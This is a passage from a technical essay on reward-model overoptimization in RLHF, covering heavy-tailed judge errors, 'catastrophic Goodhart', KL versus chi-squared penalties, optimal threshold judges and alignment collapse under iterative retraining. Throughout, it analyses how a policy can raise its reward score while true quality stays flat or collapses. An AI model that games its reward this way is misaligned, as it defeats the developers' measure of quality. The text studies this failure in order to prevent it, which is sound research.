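The first term comes from the difference in true quality and grows in proportion to λ. The second comes from the difference in noise and grows with λ², so it eventually exceeds the first. With v0 = 0.5 and v1 = 0.25, the share of good responses rises to 88% at λ = 4, returns to 50% at λ = 8 and falls to 8% at λ = 10.

Gui and colleagues prove the best-of-N version. If errors are normal and their variance is largest at one level of quality, the quality of the selected response tends to that level as N grows, which may be lower than the quality of a response chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for middling responses. Selecting for higher and higher scores then returns average quality to its starting level. They suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why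 experiments find that optimization eventually lowers quality, even though the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A score has a heavy tail, such as a power law, if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. The theorem does not assume independence. It covers language models because the score depends only on the finished text, so a policy can reproduce any reweighting of whole responses.

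The proof constructs such a policy in three steps.

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the reference probability of a score above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses to c/t, and lower all other probabilities in proportion. Each response above t adds more than t to the total, so the average score rises by roughly c or more.
3. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F(t)). Under a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

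For example, suppose scores have F(t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87. The average score above t is 1.5t, so raising the overall average by about 10 requires a probability of about 6.67/t of scoring above t.

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.67% | 0.098 |
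| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.067% | 0.013 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same increase requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats when they are exponentially distributed and at least 50 nats when they are normally distributed.

In the last row of the table, more than 99.9% of responses are distributed almost exactly as before. If the extreme scores come from errors and quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this case, in which the score can be arbitrarily high while true quality is no better than the reference policy's.

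The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider them likely when a developer caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. With a fixed β, they expect both the score and the divergence to grow without limit, and quality might grow too. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its scores are bounded and Z is finite. The theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy tail up to very large values.

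### The square-root bound

When tails are light enough, KL divergence does limit the score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, assumes that the reference policy's scores are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ², which means that for every λ

log E0[ exp( λ·(r − E0[r]) ) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where E0 averages over the reference policy. The bound then follows from a fact derived earlier, that no policy's penalized score exceeds β·log Z. Divide that inequality by β and subtract λ·E0[r] from both sides. For any policy π and any λ > 0,

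λ·( E[r] − E0[r] ) − KL(π‖π0) ≤ λ²σ²/2.

Move the divergence to the right and divide by λ:

E[r] − E0[r] ≤ KL(π‖π0)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

E[r] − E0[r] ≤ σ·√( 2·KL(π‖π0) ).

A normal distribution attains this bound, which is why an increase of 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of 50 nats. Mroueh notes that no training algorithm can exceed it. For somewhat heavier, "sub-gamma" tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence. For heavy tails, the left-hand side of the sub-Gaussian condition is infinite for every positive λ, so the argument fails.

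Bounded scores always satisfy the condition. If they lie between 0 and B, σ can be B/2, so the increase is at most B·√(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also uses this form. In the four-score example at λ = 2, the divergence is 0.93 nats, so the increase can be at most 2.05, and it is actually 0.96.

The same inequality limits how much true quality can rise or fall. If quality lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference cannot change average quality by more than 0.1, however bad the judge. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules out no possible change. Mroueh also bounds the improvement in true reward by the improvement in the judge's score minus a term for overestimation. This bound is consistent with a fall in true reward only if we assume that the judge's overestimation grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

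### Measuring the tails of real judges

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that were small even for 2024, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail decays. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

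Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 in average score. They found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, although their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

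Later work mostly agrees that reward-model scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) scored a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics with a reward model from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family. In all nine additional cases it examined, the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

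Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied a toxicity classifier's scores for text from four language models. The scores appeared to have very heavy tails on the classifier's probability scale, but the tails were light after conversion to log-odds. In another test, an apparently large difference in tail shape fell from 0.28, estimated from 100 extreme values, to 0.009 with a larger sample. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way. These results are also a reason for caution about *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates a tail index for each prompt from the sampled responses and uses it to adapt its selection rule.

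The choice of scale matters for KL-regularized training because the tilt depends on the scores' values. Best-of-N depends only on their order, so stretching the top of the scale doesn't affect it. Its results depend on whether good or bad responses dominate the highest ranks. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compared the score tails of correct and incorrect responses for several leading reward models. As this comparison predicted, best-of-N with imperfect judges often improved slowly, levelled off or got worse as N increased.

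Gui and colleagues looked for declines in true quality in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. They found few, all in code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, one reward model that saw only the answers to mathematics problems did best at N = 4, and its share of correct selections was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. When the model also saw the questions, there was no statistically supported decline. These results are weak evidence about much stronger optimization. In the four-score example, only 0.3% of samples of 32 responses would contain the fault.

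### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π0(y) over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·[ π(y)/π0(y) ] − 1.

A policy that always gives the same response, whose reference probability is 0.0001, has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. In the four-score example, the policy switches to the worthless responses as λ increases from 5 to 10. Over that range, KL rises from 2.7 to 8.7 nats and chi-squared rises from 166 to 9,150.

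Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee true quality. Their theorem also covers agents that take many actions in sequence, but for a single response it has a short proof. Rescale the score and true quality so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call the results s and t. Let ρ > 0 be their correlation under that policy. Then

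s = ρ·t + √(1 − ρ²)·w,

where w also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E[w] = Σ π0(y)·[ π(y)/π0(y) − 1 ]·w(y) ≤ √χ².

Averaging the expression for s over the policy's responses and rearranging gives

E[t] ≥ ( E[s] − √( (1 − ρ²)·χ² ) ) / ρ.

The designer can therefore maximize the score minus a penalty of σ·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the penalized score is higher than under the reference policy, true quality is higher too.

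In the four-score example, this weight is about 0.055. Zhang and colleagues show that the optimal policy under a chi-squared limit multiplies each response's reference probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold, or by zero if it does not. At a weight of 0.055, the threshold is about 1.82, and the policy gives responses with a score of 2 about 99.3% of the time and top-scoring ones 0.7% of the time. Its average quality is 0.89, higher than the KL-regularized policy's at any pressure. But if the designer cuts the weight to 0.009, the policy gives only top-scoring responses, which are worthless.

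When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the average score a lot with very little KL divergence. Limiting chi-squared divergence also prevents this, as long as the scores have finite variance. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average score cannot rise by more than σ·√χ². With the 1/t³ tail, an increase of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, such as 1/t^1.5, the three-step construction again needs almost no divergence.

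The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true reward. With the best penalty weight for each, the median true reward was 16.94 under chi-squared and 16.81 under KL, compared with 16.37 for the original model and 9.16 without any penalty. The 0.13 gap between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs. In four simulated control tasks, such as traffic management and insulin dosing, neither divergence did better in every comparison. The choice of divergence usually mattered less than whether the penalty covered the situations an agent reached or only the actions it chose in them. This distinction disappears when a model gives one response per prompt.

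Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi divergences as penalties, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves their ranking. Under KL, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. But they used the same penalty weight throughout, and a policy's Rényi divergence from the reference never decreases as the order rises. Some of the stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty that kept the policy closer to the reference.

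A penalty on rare responses also discourages excellent ones, since neither divergence depends on quality. How much a developer needs the penalty depends on the judge's errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training with a KL penalty worked much better than training without one when the judge was an ordinary reward model, but worse when the judge had been fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

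## The judge designer's best strategy

A designer who can predict the follower's response can choose the judge with that response in mind, as Jury does when she picks a classifier. In the classic game, Jury usually makes acceptance harder. A judge designer who can measure quality accurately should do the opposite and exaggerate her preferences.

### The best published classifier

Hardt and colleagues solve Jury's problem for separable costs, c(x,y) = max{0, c2(y) − c1(x)}. For any classifier f, let s be the lowest value of c2 among the features f accepts. An agent with original features x can get accepted at a cost below 2 exactly when c1(x) > s − 2, so two classifiers with the same s accept the same agents. Jury therefore loses nothing by accepting all features with c2(y) ≥ s, and she only has to choose s.

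In the book example, c1 and c2 are both 0.04 times the number of books. The raised threshold of 149 books corresponds to s = 5.96, so the school admits households whose original number of books gives a c1 above 3.96, which means 100 or more books.

If Jury has only a sample of m labelled agents, she needs to try at most m + 1 positions of the bar, because every other position gives the same results on the sample as one of these. She keeps the position with the fewest errors. This works even when the true labels follow a rule that no efficient algorithm could learn, because she doesn't try to learn the rule. The best bar can still misclassify many agents, for example when deserving and undeserving households own the same numbers of books.

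Other cost functions can make the problem intractable. Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compute Jury's best payoff to within 1/|X|^η, where |X| is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. This holds even if Jury knows every label and the cost function is an ordinary distance. The result does not rule out an efficient algorithm that comes within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.

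The proof uses only two distances. Agents will move 1.5 to be accepted, but not 2.5. Jury wants to accept certain agents but cannot accept their original features, because a huge group of undeserving agents is only 1.5 away and would move there. She has to accept intermediate features instead, and each of these lets in other undeserving agents. Finding a set of intermediate features that gains more than it loses amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle.

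The KL penalty has no such distances between responses. Raising the score of one response takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know which responses are close to each other. This makes her problem much easier than Jury's.

### Full marks above a threshold

Wang and colleagues state the designer's problem as follows. For each prompt, choose scores with 0 ≤ r(y) ≤ B to maximize

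E[u(y)] under π⋆, where π⋆(y) is proportional to π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The designer knows u but does not have to use it as the score. Without the limit B, the problem would have no solution, because she could always bring the probability of the best response closer to 1 by raising its score.

They prove that the best judge gives B to every response whose quality exceeds some threshold m and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average quality that the policy ends up with. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument is available. Write w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), which lies between 1 and k = exp(B/β). Average quality after optimization is

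V = Σ π0(y)·w(y)·u(y) / Σ π0(y)·w(y).

Since V is a weighted average of the values u(y), giving a response more weight raises V exactly when u(y) > V. At the optimum, every response with u(y) > V must therefore have the highest weight, k, and every response with u(y) < V the lowest, 1, which proves the theorem with m = V.

To confirm that this gives the true maximum, define

F(m) = Σ π0(y)·w_m(y)·( u(y) − m ),

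where w_m(y) is k if u(y) ≥ m and 1 otherwise. No other weights between 1 and k make this sum larger, because w_m gives the most weight to the positive terms and the least to the negative ones. F falls continuously as m rises and crosses zero once, at a value m*. For any permitted weights, then,

Σ π0(y)·w(y)·( u(y) − m* ) ≤ 0,

which rearranges to V ≤ m*. The threshold weights reach equality, so no judge does better.

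In both games, the best strategy is to set a threshold. Jury ranks features by the cost of reaching them and uses the labels only to decide where the threshold goes. The judge designer ranks responses by quality, and the reference policy and B/β affect only where she sets her threshold.

Because m depends on the prompt, a response that gets full marks on a hard prompt might get none on an easy one. The best judge for training is therefore a poor measure of absolute quality across prompts.

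### Scale and shape

Wang and colleagues motivate their approach with the political example, in which scores of 0 and 3 give an expected quality of 1.69, compared with 1.23 for the user's true values of 1 and 2. As we saw earlier, lowering β to 1/3 would have the same effect, so the whole gain comes from scale. The gain also requires more movement, with the KL divergence rising from 0.07 to 1.00 nats.

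We need at least three responses to isolate the effect of shape. Suppose their reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and their qualities are 0, 1 and 2, with B = 2 and β = 1. All three judges below use the full range of scores.

| Scores for the three responses | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (truthful) | 1.064 | 0.297 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1.085 | 0.408 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 1.039 | 0.394 |

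Only the second judge meets the theorem's condition, because its threshold of 1.085 separates the best response from the other two. The third judge gives full marks to a response of quality 1, which is below the average of 1.039.

The gain from the threshold is only 0.02, and the policy moves further to get it. If the designer limited the divergence instead of the scores, truthful scores would be best. A tilt by u maximizes E[u] − KL/λ, so no other policy with the same divergence has higher average quality. In this example, truthful scores reach a divergence of 0.408 when β is about 0.86, with an average quality of 1.167. The threshold is best when scores are capped and β is fixed, but a designer who can also set β and cares about divergence would do better to score truthfully and lower β.

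The shape of the scoring function matters more when quality has outliers. For example, three responses might have qualities of 0, 9 and 10 and reference probabilities of 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1, again with B = 2 and β = 1. Stretching truthful scores to fill the range gives 0, 1.8 and 2, which raises average quality from 9.09 to 9.12. The gain is small because most of the range is spent separating the very bad response, which almost never occurs, from the other two. Threshold scores of 0, 0 and 2 instead raise average quality to 9.45.

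### Finding the threshold

A designer cannot sum over every possible response, but she can average over a sample from the reference policy. Since F is decreasing, Wang and colleagues find its root by bisection. They evaluate F at the midpoint of an interval that contains the root, keep the upper half if F is positive or the lower half if it is negative, and repeat. In the three-response example, F is 0.14 at m = 1, −0.68 at 1.5 and −0.27 at 1.25, so the root lies between 1 and 1.25. A few more steps give 1.085.

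A threshold estimated from a small sample can be wrong. In this example, ten draws have a 35% chance of missing the best response. The estimated threshold then falls below 1, and the middling response gets full marks along with the best one. The loss is modest, because average quality is still 1.039.

A hard threshold also reacts sharply to small errors in measuring quality. A response just below m gets nothing, while one just above it gets B. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a soft version,

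r(y) = B / ( 1 + exp(−α·(u(y) − m)) ),

where α controls how steeply the score rises around the threshold. At α = 0 every response scores B/2 and the policy stays at the reference. As α grows, the scores approach the hard threshold. They also prove that, when quality itself is bounded by B, some value of α does at least as well as truthful scores.

Smoothing can lower average quality, so the designer has to find a suitable α. In the three-response example, average quality is 1.064 with truthful scores, 0.914 with smoothing at α = 2, and 1.074 at α = 10.

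### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the soft version on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of requests to a chat assistant, and SHP, a collection of Reddit posts. Public reward models from the Skywork family stood in for true quality.

They used two existing methods that adjust the choice of each token as the language model generates text, without retraining the model. ARGS applies the reward model directly to the ten most likely next tokens. Controlled Decoding (CD) trains a network to predict the final score from an unfinished response, using ten sampled responses per prompt. The table gives average reward on 1,000 test prompts. "Min–max" means rescaling each prompt's scores to fill the range from 0 to B.

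| Model, prompts and method | Unadjusted model | Raw scores | Min–max | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

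The soft threshold had the highest average every time, beating the next best by 0.06 to 0.27. Standardizing the scores by their mean and standard deviation always did worse than using the raw scores. The table omits CD with Llama because that method did not improve on the unadjusted model even with raw scores. In another test with the larger Gemma-2-27B, the soft threshold scored −6.31, compared with −6.80 for raw scores and −6.48 for min–max.

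The threshold's position also seems to matter. With Qwen on SHP, setting the threshold at the sample's average quality gave 3.30 under ARGS and 3.18 under CD, lower than the 3.40 and 3.37 in the table.

However, these experiments do not test the theorem's exact optimum. To avoid numerical problems, Wang and colleagues capped k at 2 when they computed the threshold. In one ARGS run, with B = 15 and 1/β = 0.5, k would be about 1,800 if the full range applied. They also lowered B on prompts whose sampled scores were close together. In the three-response example, setting k to 2 moves the threshold from 1.085 to 0.714. A hard judge with the lower threshold gives full marks to the middling response and does worse than truthful scores. The experiments support a method inspired by the theorem, but the method may work for reasons other than those in the proof.

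The reward model both guided the responses and graded them, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate 300 pairs of responses in each comparison on a scale from 1 to 10. The soft threshold's response was rated at least as high as the other in 67% of pairs against raw scores, 70% against min–max and 67% against standardized scores. These figures count ties as successes, and Wang and colleagues don't report how common ties were. If a third of the pairs were ties, two equally good methods would each reach 67%. The ratings give little reason to think that the higher rewards came with lower quality, but they are weak evidence of an improvement.

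Another experiment supports the cap on scores more directly. When the researchers raised the reward strength 1/β from 0.5 to 2 for ARGS with uncapped rewards, the average reward rose, but GPT-4's win-tie rate against the unadjusted model fell below 40%. Capping the reward at 2 for each token prevented this decline. The theory only partly explains this result. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence for these token-by-token methods is at most T·B/β, where T is the number of tokens. With 128 tokens, B = 10 and 1/β = 0.5, the bound is 640 nats, which is too loose to restrict the divergence much.

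### When the designer does not know quality

The theorem assumes that the designer knows u, but in practice she has a reward model that only estimates it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of estimation error by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to the reward that guided ARGS, while grading with the original reward. With Qwen, the soft threshold's result fell from 3.33 to 3.31 on HH-RLHF and stayed at 3.40 on SHP.

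Raw scores on SHP did slightly better with noise than without it, 3.31 against 3.26, so differences of about 0.05 may be due to chance. The test is also easy because the noise was unrelated to quality, and we have seen that such errors do much less harm than errors that favour bad responses.

A harder test used one reward model to guide the responses and another to grade them.

| Guide | Grader | Raw scores | Min–max | Soft threshold |
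|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.60 | −4.52 |

The soft threshold still came first, though barely in the last row. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen ranked 40% of response pairs in opposite orders and agreed on the best of ten responses for only 20% of prompts. For UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama, the figures were 31% and 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the greater disagreement explains the smaller gain. This is plausible, but the graders' scores are on different scales, so a gain of 0.06 on one is not directly comparable with 0.31 on another. The test also can't reveal a flaw that the reward models share.

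If the designer knows the average quality a(s) of responses at each score s, she can replace u with a(s) throughout the proof, which shows that she should give full marks wherever a(s) exceeds the threshold. For example, if she knows that the very highest scores usually indicate a fault, she should give those responses no marks.

The risk is that the designer mistakes the scores for quality. In the earlier four-score example, quality rises with scores from 0 to 2, but the 0.01% of responses that score 3 are worthless. The table compares the true quality she gets when she makes this mistake and stretches the scores to the range from 0 to B, or uses a hard threshold instead.

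| B/β | Stretched scores | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

At B/β = 5 and 9, the threshold lies between 1 and 2. Responses that score 2 and 3 both get full marks, so optimization leaves the odds between them at 999 to 1, and the faulty responses, which score 3, stay rare. Once B/β exceeds about 9.5, the threshold rises above 2, so only the faulty responses get full marks and quality collapses. A threshold protects against errors at the top of the scale under moderate optimization pressure, but it can fail more suddenly than truthful scores as the pressure increases.

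### Guarding against movement or encouraging it

The school raises its bar from 100 books to 149 because it gains nothing from the purchases that the bar prompts. Frankel and Kartik's designer similarly commits to a lower sensitivity so that agents will inflate less. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' designer makes her judge more sensitive around the threshold than her own preferences are. All three leaders adjust for the response they foresee, but the first two foresee more movement than they want and the third foresees less.

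Unlike unread books, which don't change the child, a policy shift toward a better response gives the user something better. The KL penalty discourages changes that the designer wants, and larger scores help to overcome it.

A school could also want movement, if books really did educate children, but unlike a judge designer it could not increase the incentive.

The case for exaggeration holds only if the scores are accurate. When the judge rewards faults, some of the movement toward higher scores is worthless, like buying books that nobody reads, and the designer has a reason to restrain it. The cap B does this, as the school's higher bar did, but it also limits the movement the designer wants.

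### If scores cost money

Economists have studied a related problem in which an entrepreneur raises money from an investor and then secretly influences the project's return. *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) shows that the best contract in a benchmark version is debt, which pays the investor a fixed amount, or the whole return if the project earns less. Among limited-liability contracts with the same expected payment, debt has the lowest variance, and in this model the variance measures the welfare lost through excessive risk and lack of effort.

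Hebert's entrepreneur resembles a KL-regularized policy. *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2026) explains that this entrepreneur can choose any distribution of returns at a cost measured by a divergence. Hebert's result holds for the KL divergence without further conditions on the investor's payment, whereas most other divergences also require that the payment never fall as the return rises.

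Wang and colleagues also compare their problem to a contract, where the judge corresponds to the payment schedule and B to the limit on payments. Their best judge jumps from 0 to B, but under a debt contract the entrepreneur's share rises gradually once the debt is paid. The two differ because a payment costs the person who makes it, while a score is only a number in a training objective.

We can see this by changing the problem so that the judge designer pays each score herself. She now maximizes W = E[u − r], with r ≥ 0 and no upper limit. Raising r(y) slightly costs her π(y) per unit of increase, but also draws probability toward y. The net effect is

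π(y)·[ ( u(y) − r(y) − W )/β − 1 ].

This is zero when u(y) − r(y) = D, where D = W + β. If a response is worth more than D, the designer keeps D and gives the rest as reward. Otherwise she gives no reward and keeps all of u(y). Her share is therefore min(u(y), D), which is what a lender receives under a debt contract.

In the three-response example with β = 1, D is 1.51, so the best response gets a score of 0.49 and the others get 0. The designer's average net gain over the reference policy is only 0.014. When giving scores doesn't reduce her payoff, she gives the best response the maximum of 2, and she would give it more without the cap.

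### Misjudging the follower

A leader who plans around the follower's response can choose a bad rule if they predict that response incorrectly. Suppose half of all households own 99 books and don't deserve a place, while the other half own 100 and do. At 0.04 per book, a bar of 149 books separates them perfectly, because deserving households will pay 1.96 to reach it but undeserving households won't pay 2.00. If books actually cost 0.0396, undeserving households can reach the bar for 1.98, so everyone gets in and accuracy falls to 50%.

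Assuming a low price is no safer. If the school assumes a price of 0.0396, the perfect bar is 150 books. If the true price is 0.04, the deserving households would have to spend exactly 2 to reach that bar, so nobody gets in and accuracy is again 50%. In both cases the school misjudged the price by about 1%.

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove that this can happen for a broad class of costs. For any two different cost functions in this class, some population has a perfect linear classifier under each cost, but a classifier that is perfect under the assumed cost may do no better than chance under the true one.

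That population is a worst case, so they also examine a more ordinary one with two normally distributed classes. Let each class's mean lie a distance μ from the boundary, with standard deviation σ, and let e be the designer's error in predicting how far agents can shift their scores. The extra share of mistakes is

Φ(μ/σ) − ½·[ Φ((μ − e)/σ) + Φ((μ + e)/σ) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ and e are both 3σ, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 75%. Such an error is easiest to make with features that are cheap to change. An agent willing to spend 2 can move 100 units at a price of 0.02 and 200 units at 0.01, so a tiny error in the price becomes a large error in the movement.

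The spam experiment of Hardt and colleagues is more encouraging. They used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs. In one set of tests, the assumed cost vector pointed about 23 degrees away from the true one, and the assumed cost left out a term in the true cost. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier built without accounting for gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little. The two results are compatible, because planning for roughly the right response can be better than planning for none and still be much worse than planning for the exact one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the classifier that does best under the worst cost in a plausible set, and they give efficient algorithms for a tractable version of the problem.

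A KL-regularized policy is more forgiving of an error in β. By the covariance rule, average quality changes with λ = 1/β at the rate Cov(u,r). A quantity that varies within a range of width R has a standard deviation of at most R/2, so if quality varies within such a range and scores lie between 0 and B, the covariance is at most R·B/4 in size. An error of Δλ therefore changes average quality by at most

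R·B·|Δλ| / 4,

whatever the reference policy. This short derivation is ours. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst case rules out any comparable guarantee for the classic game.

The next table uses the three-response example again. The designer expects β = 1 and gives 2 to the best response and 0 to the others, but the true β is different.

| True β | Average quality with her judge | Best possible with B = 2 |
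|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.764 | 1.764 |
| 0.9 | 1.177 | 1.177 |
| 1.1 | 1.011 | 1.011 |
| 1.25 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.806 |

Her judge remains optimal until β exceeds about 1.12. Beyond that point, the best threshold is below 1 and the middling response should also get full marks. Even when β is twice what she expected, she loses only 0.086 compared with the best judge she could have chosen.

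The guarantee weakens when the scores are large relative to β. With a pass/fail judge, a 1% error in β changes the log-odds of passing by about 0.05 when B/β is 5, but by about 5 when B/β is 500. In the second case, a response that needs an advantage of almost exactly B to become common can go from rare to dominant, much as the households with 99 books all got in when the price fell by 1%.

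## Who moves first, and what happens when the judge is retrained

A designer who wrongly predicts how the policy will adapt to the judge can observe what it does and then fit a new judge. Many developers do this routinely, collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model on them, optimizing again and repeating. This breaks the strategic classification model's assumption that the judge stays fixed, and makes it less clear which side leads.

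### Speed and foresight

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If the spam filter stays unchanged for months, the spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the filter leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours, this week's emails will mostly face a filter that has already adapted to them. Spammers then do best by choosing emails that will get through after the retraining, which makes them the leaders.

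Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the gap in speed is large enough, play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. This result also depends on the slower side learning to allow for the other's reaction.

The designer can do better by following than by leading. In one of their examples, a designer predicts an outcome from a feature with mean 0, variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and agents can raise the feature by up to 2. If they all raise it by m, the weight with the lowest squared error is 1/(1 + m²), which raises their predicted outcomes by m/(1 + m²). Agents who lead choose m = 1, because a larger shift would lower the weight too much. The weight is then 0.5, and predictions rise by 0.5. If the designer leads, agents raise the feature by the full 2 and her best weight is 0.2, so predictions rise by only 0.4. Her avoidable loss is also higher, at 0.40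 instead of 0.25. These results depend on the regression having no constant term. With one, the designer could subtract the common shift and have no avoidable loss.

In ordinary training, the policy goes through many updates against one judge, so the judge leads. If developers retrain the judge almost to convergence between policy updates, the policy becomes the slower side. But standard algorithms optimize the current scores without accounting for how retraining will change them, so in this case neither side leads in the Stackelberg sense.

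### Alignment collapse

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this situation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. The reward model minimizes its prediction error on the policy's responses. The policy maximizes its average score minus the KL penalty, using the scores the reward model will give after retraining on those responses.

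The gradient of the policy's objective therefore has two parts. One is the usual policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The other, the "parameter-steering" term, measures how the policy's responses change the reward model and thereby future scores. Gauthier and colleagues show that the two together amount to optimizing an effective reward,

r(y) + g·I(y).

Here I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters per unit of extra weight on y in its training data, and g is the rate at which the average score changes with those parameters. Standard training drops the second term. The policy then moves toward responses that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy has moved toward other responses that it overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

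A small example of our own shows how it can happen. A response can be too short, the right length or too long, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true quality 0, 1 and 0. The judge must score responses with a straight line, a + b·length, where the three lengths are 0, 1 and 2. In each round, the designer fits the line to the policy's responses by least squares, and the policy then becomes the exponential tilt for the new scores. The table gives the share of responses with the right length.

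| Round | λ = 2, latest data | λ = 5, latest data | λ = 5, data from all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 37% | 7% | 35% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 5 | 36% | 2% | 37% |
| Eventually | 35% | 2% and 0.4% in turn | 37% |

Most reference responses are too short, so the first judge rewards length. At λ = 5 the policy overshoots, and most of its responses are too long. The next judge therefore rewards brevity, and the policy overshoots in the other direction. This alternation continues with each new judge.

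Foresight would prevent this. Because the judge can add a constant to every score, a least-squares fit makes its average error zero on the policy's own responses. The average score after retraining is then equal to average true quality, and a policy that fully anticipates the retraining maximizes

E[u(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0).

In this case the steering term is exactly u(y) − r(y). At λ = 5, the best policy gives the right length 98% of the time, even though the judge is still linear. Our derivation assumes accurate labels and exact retraining. It doesn't cover judges trained on comparisons, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the comparisons.

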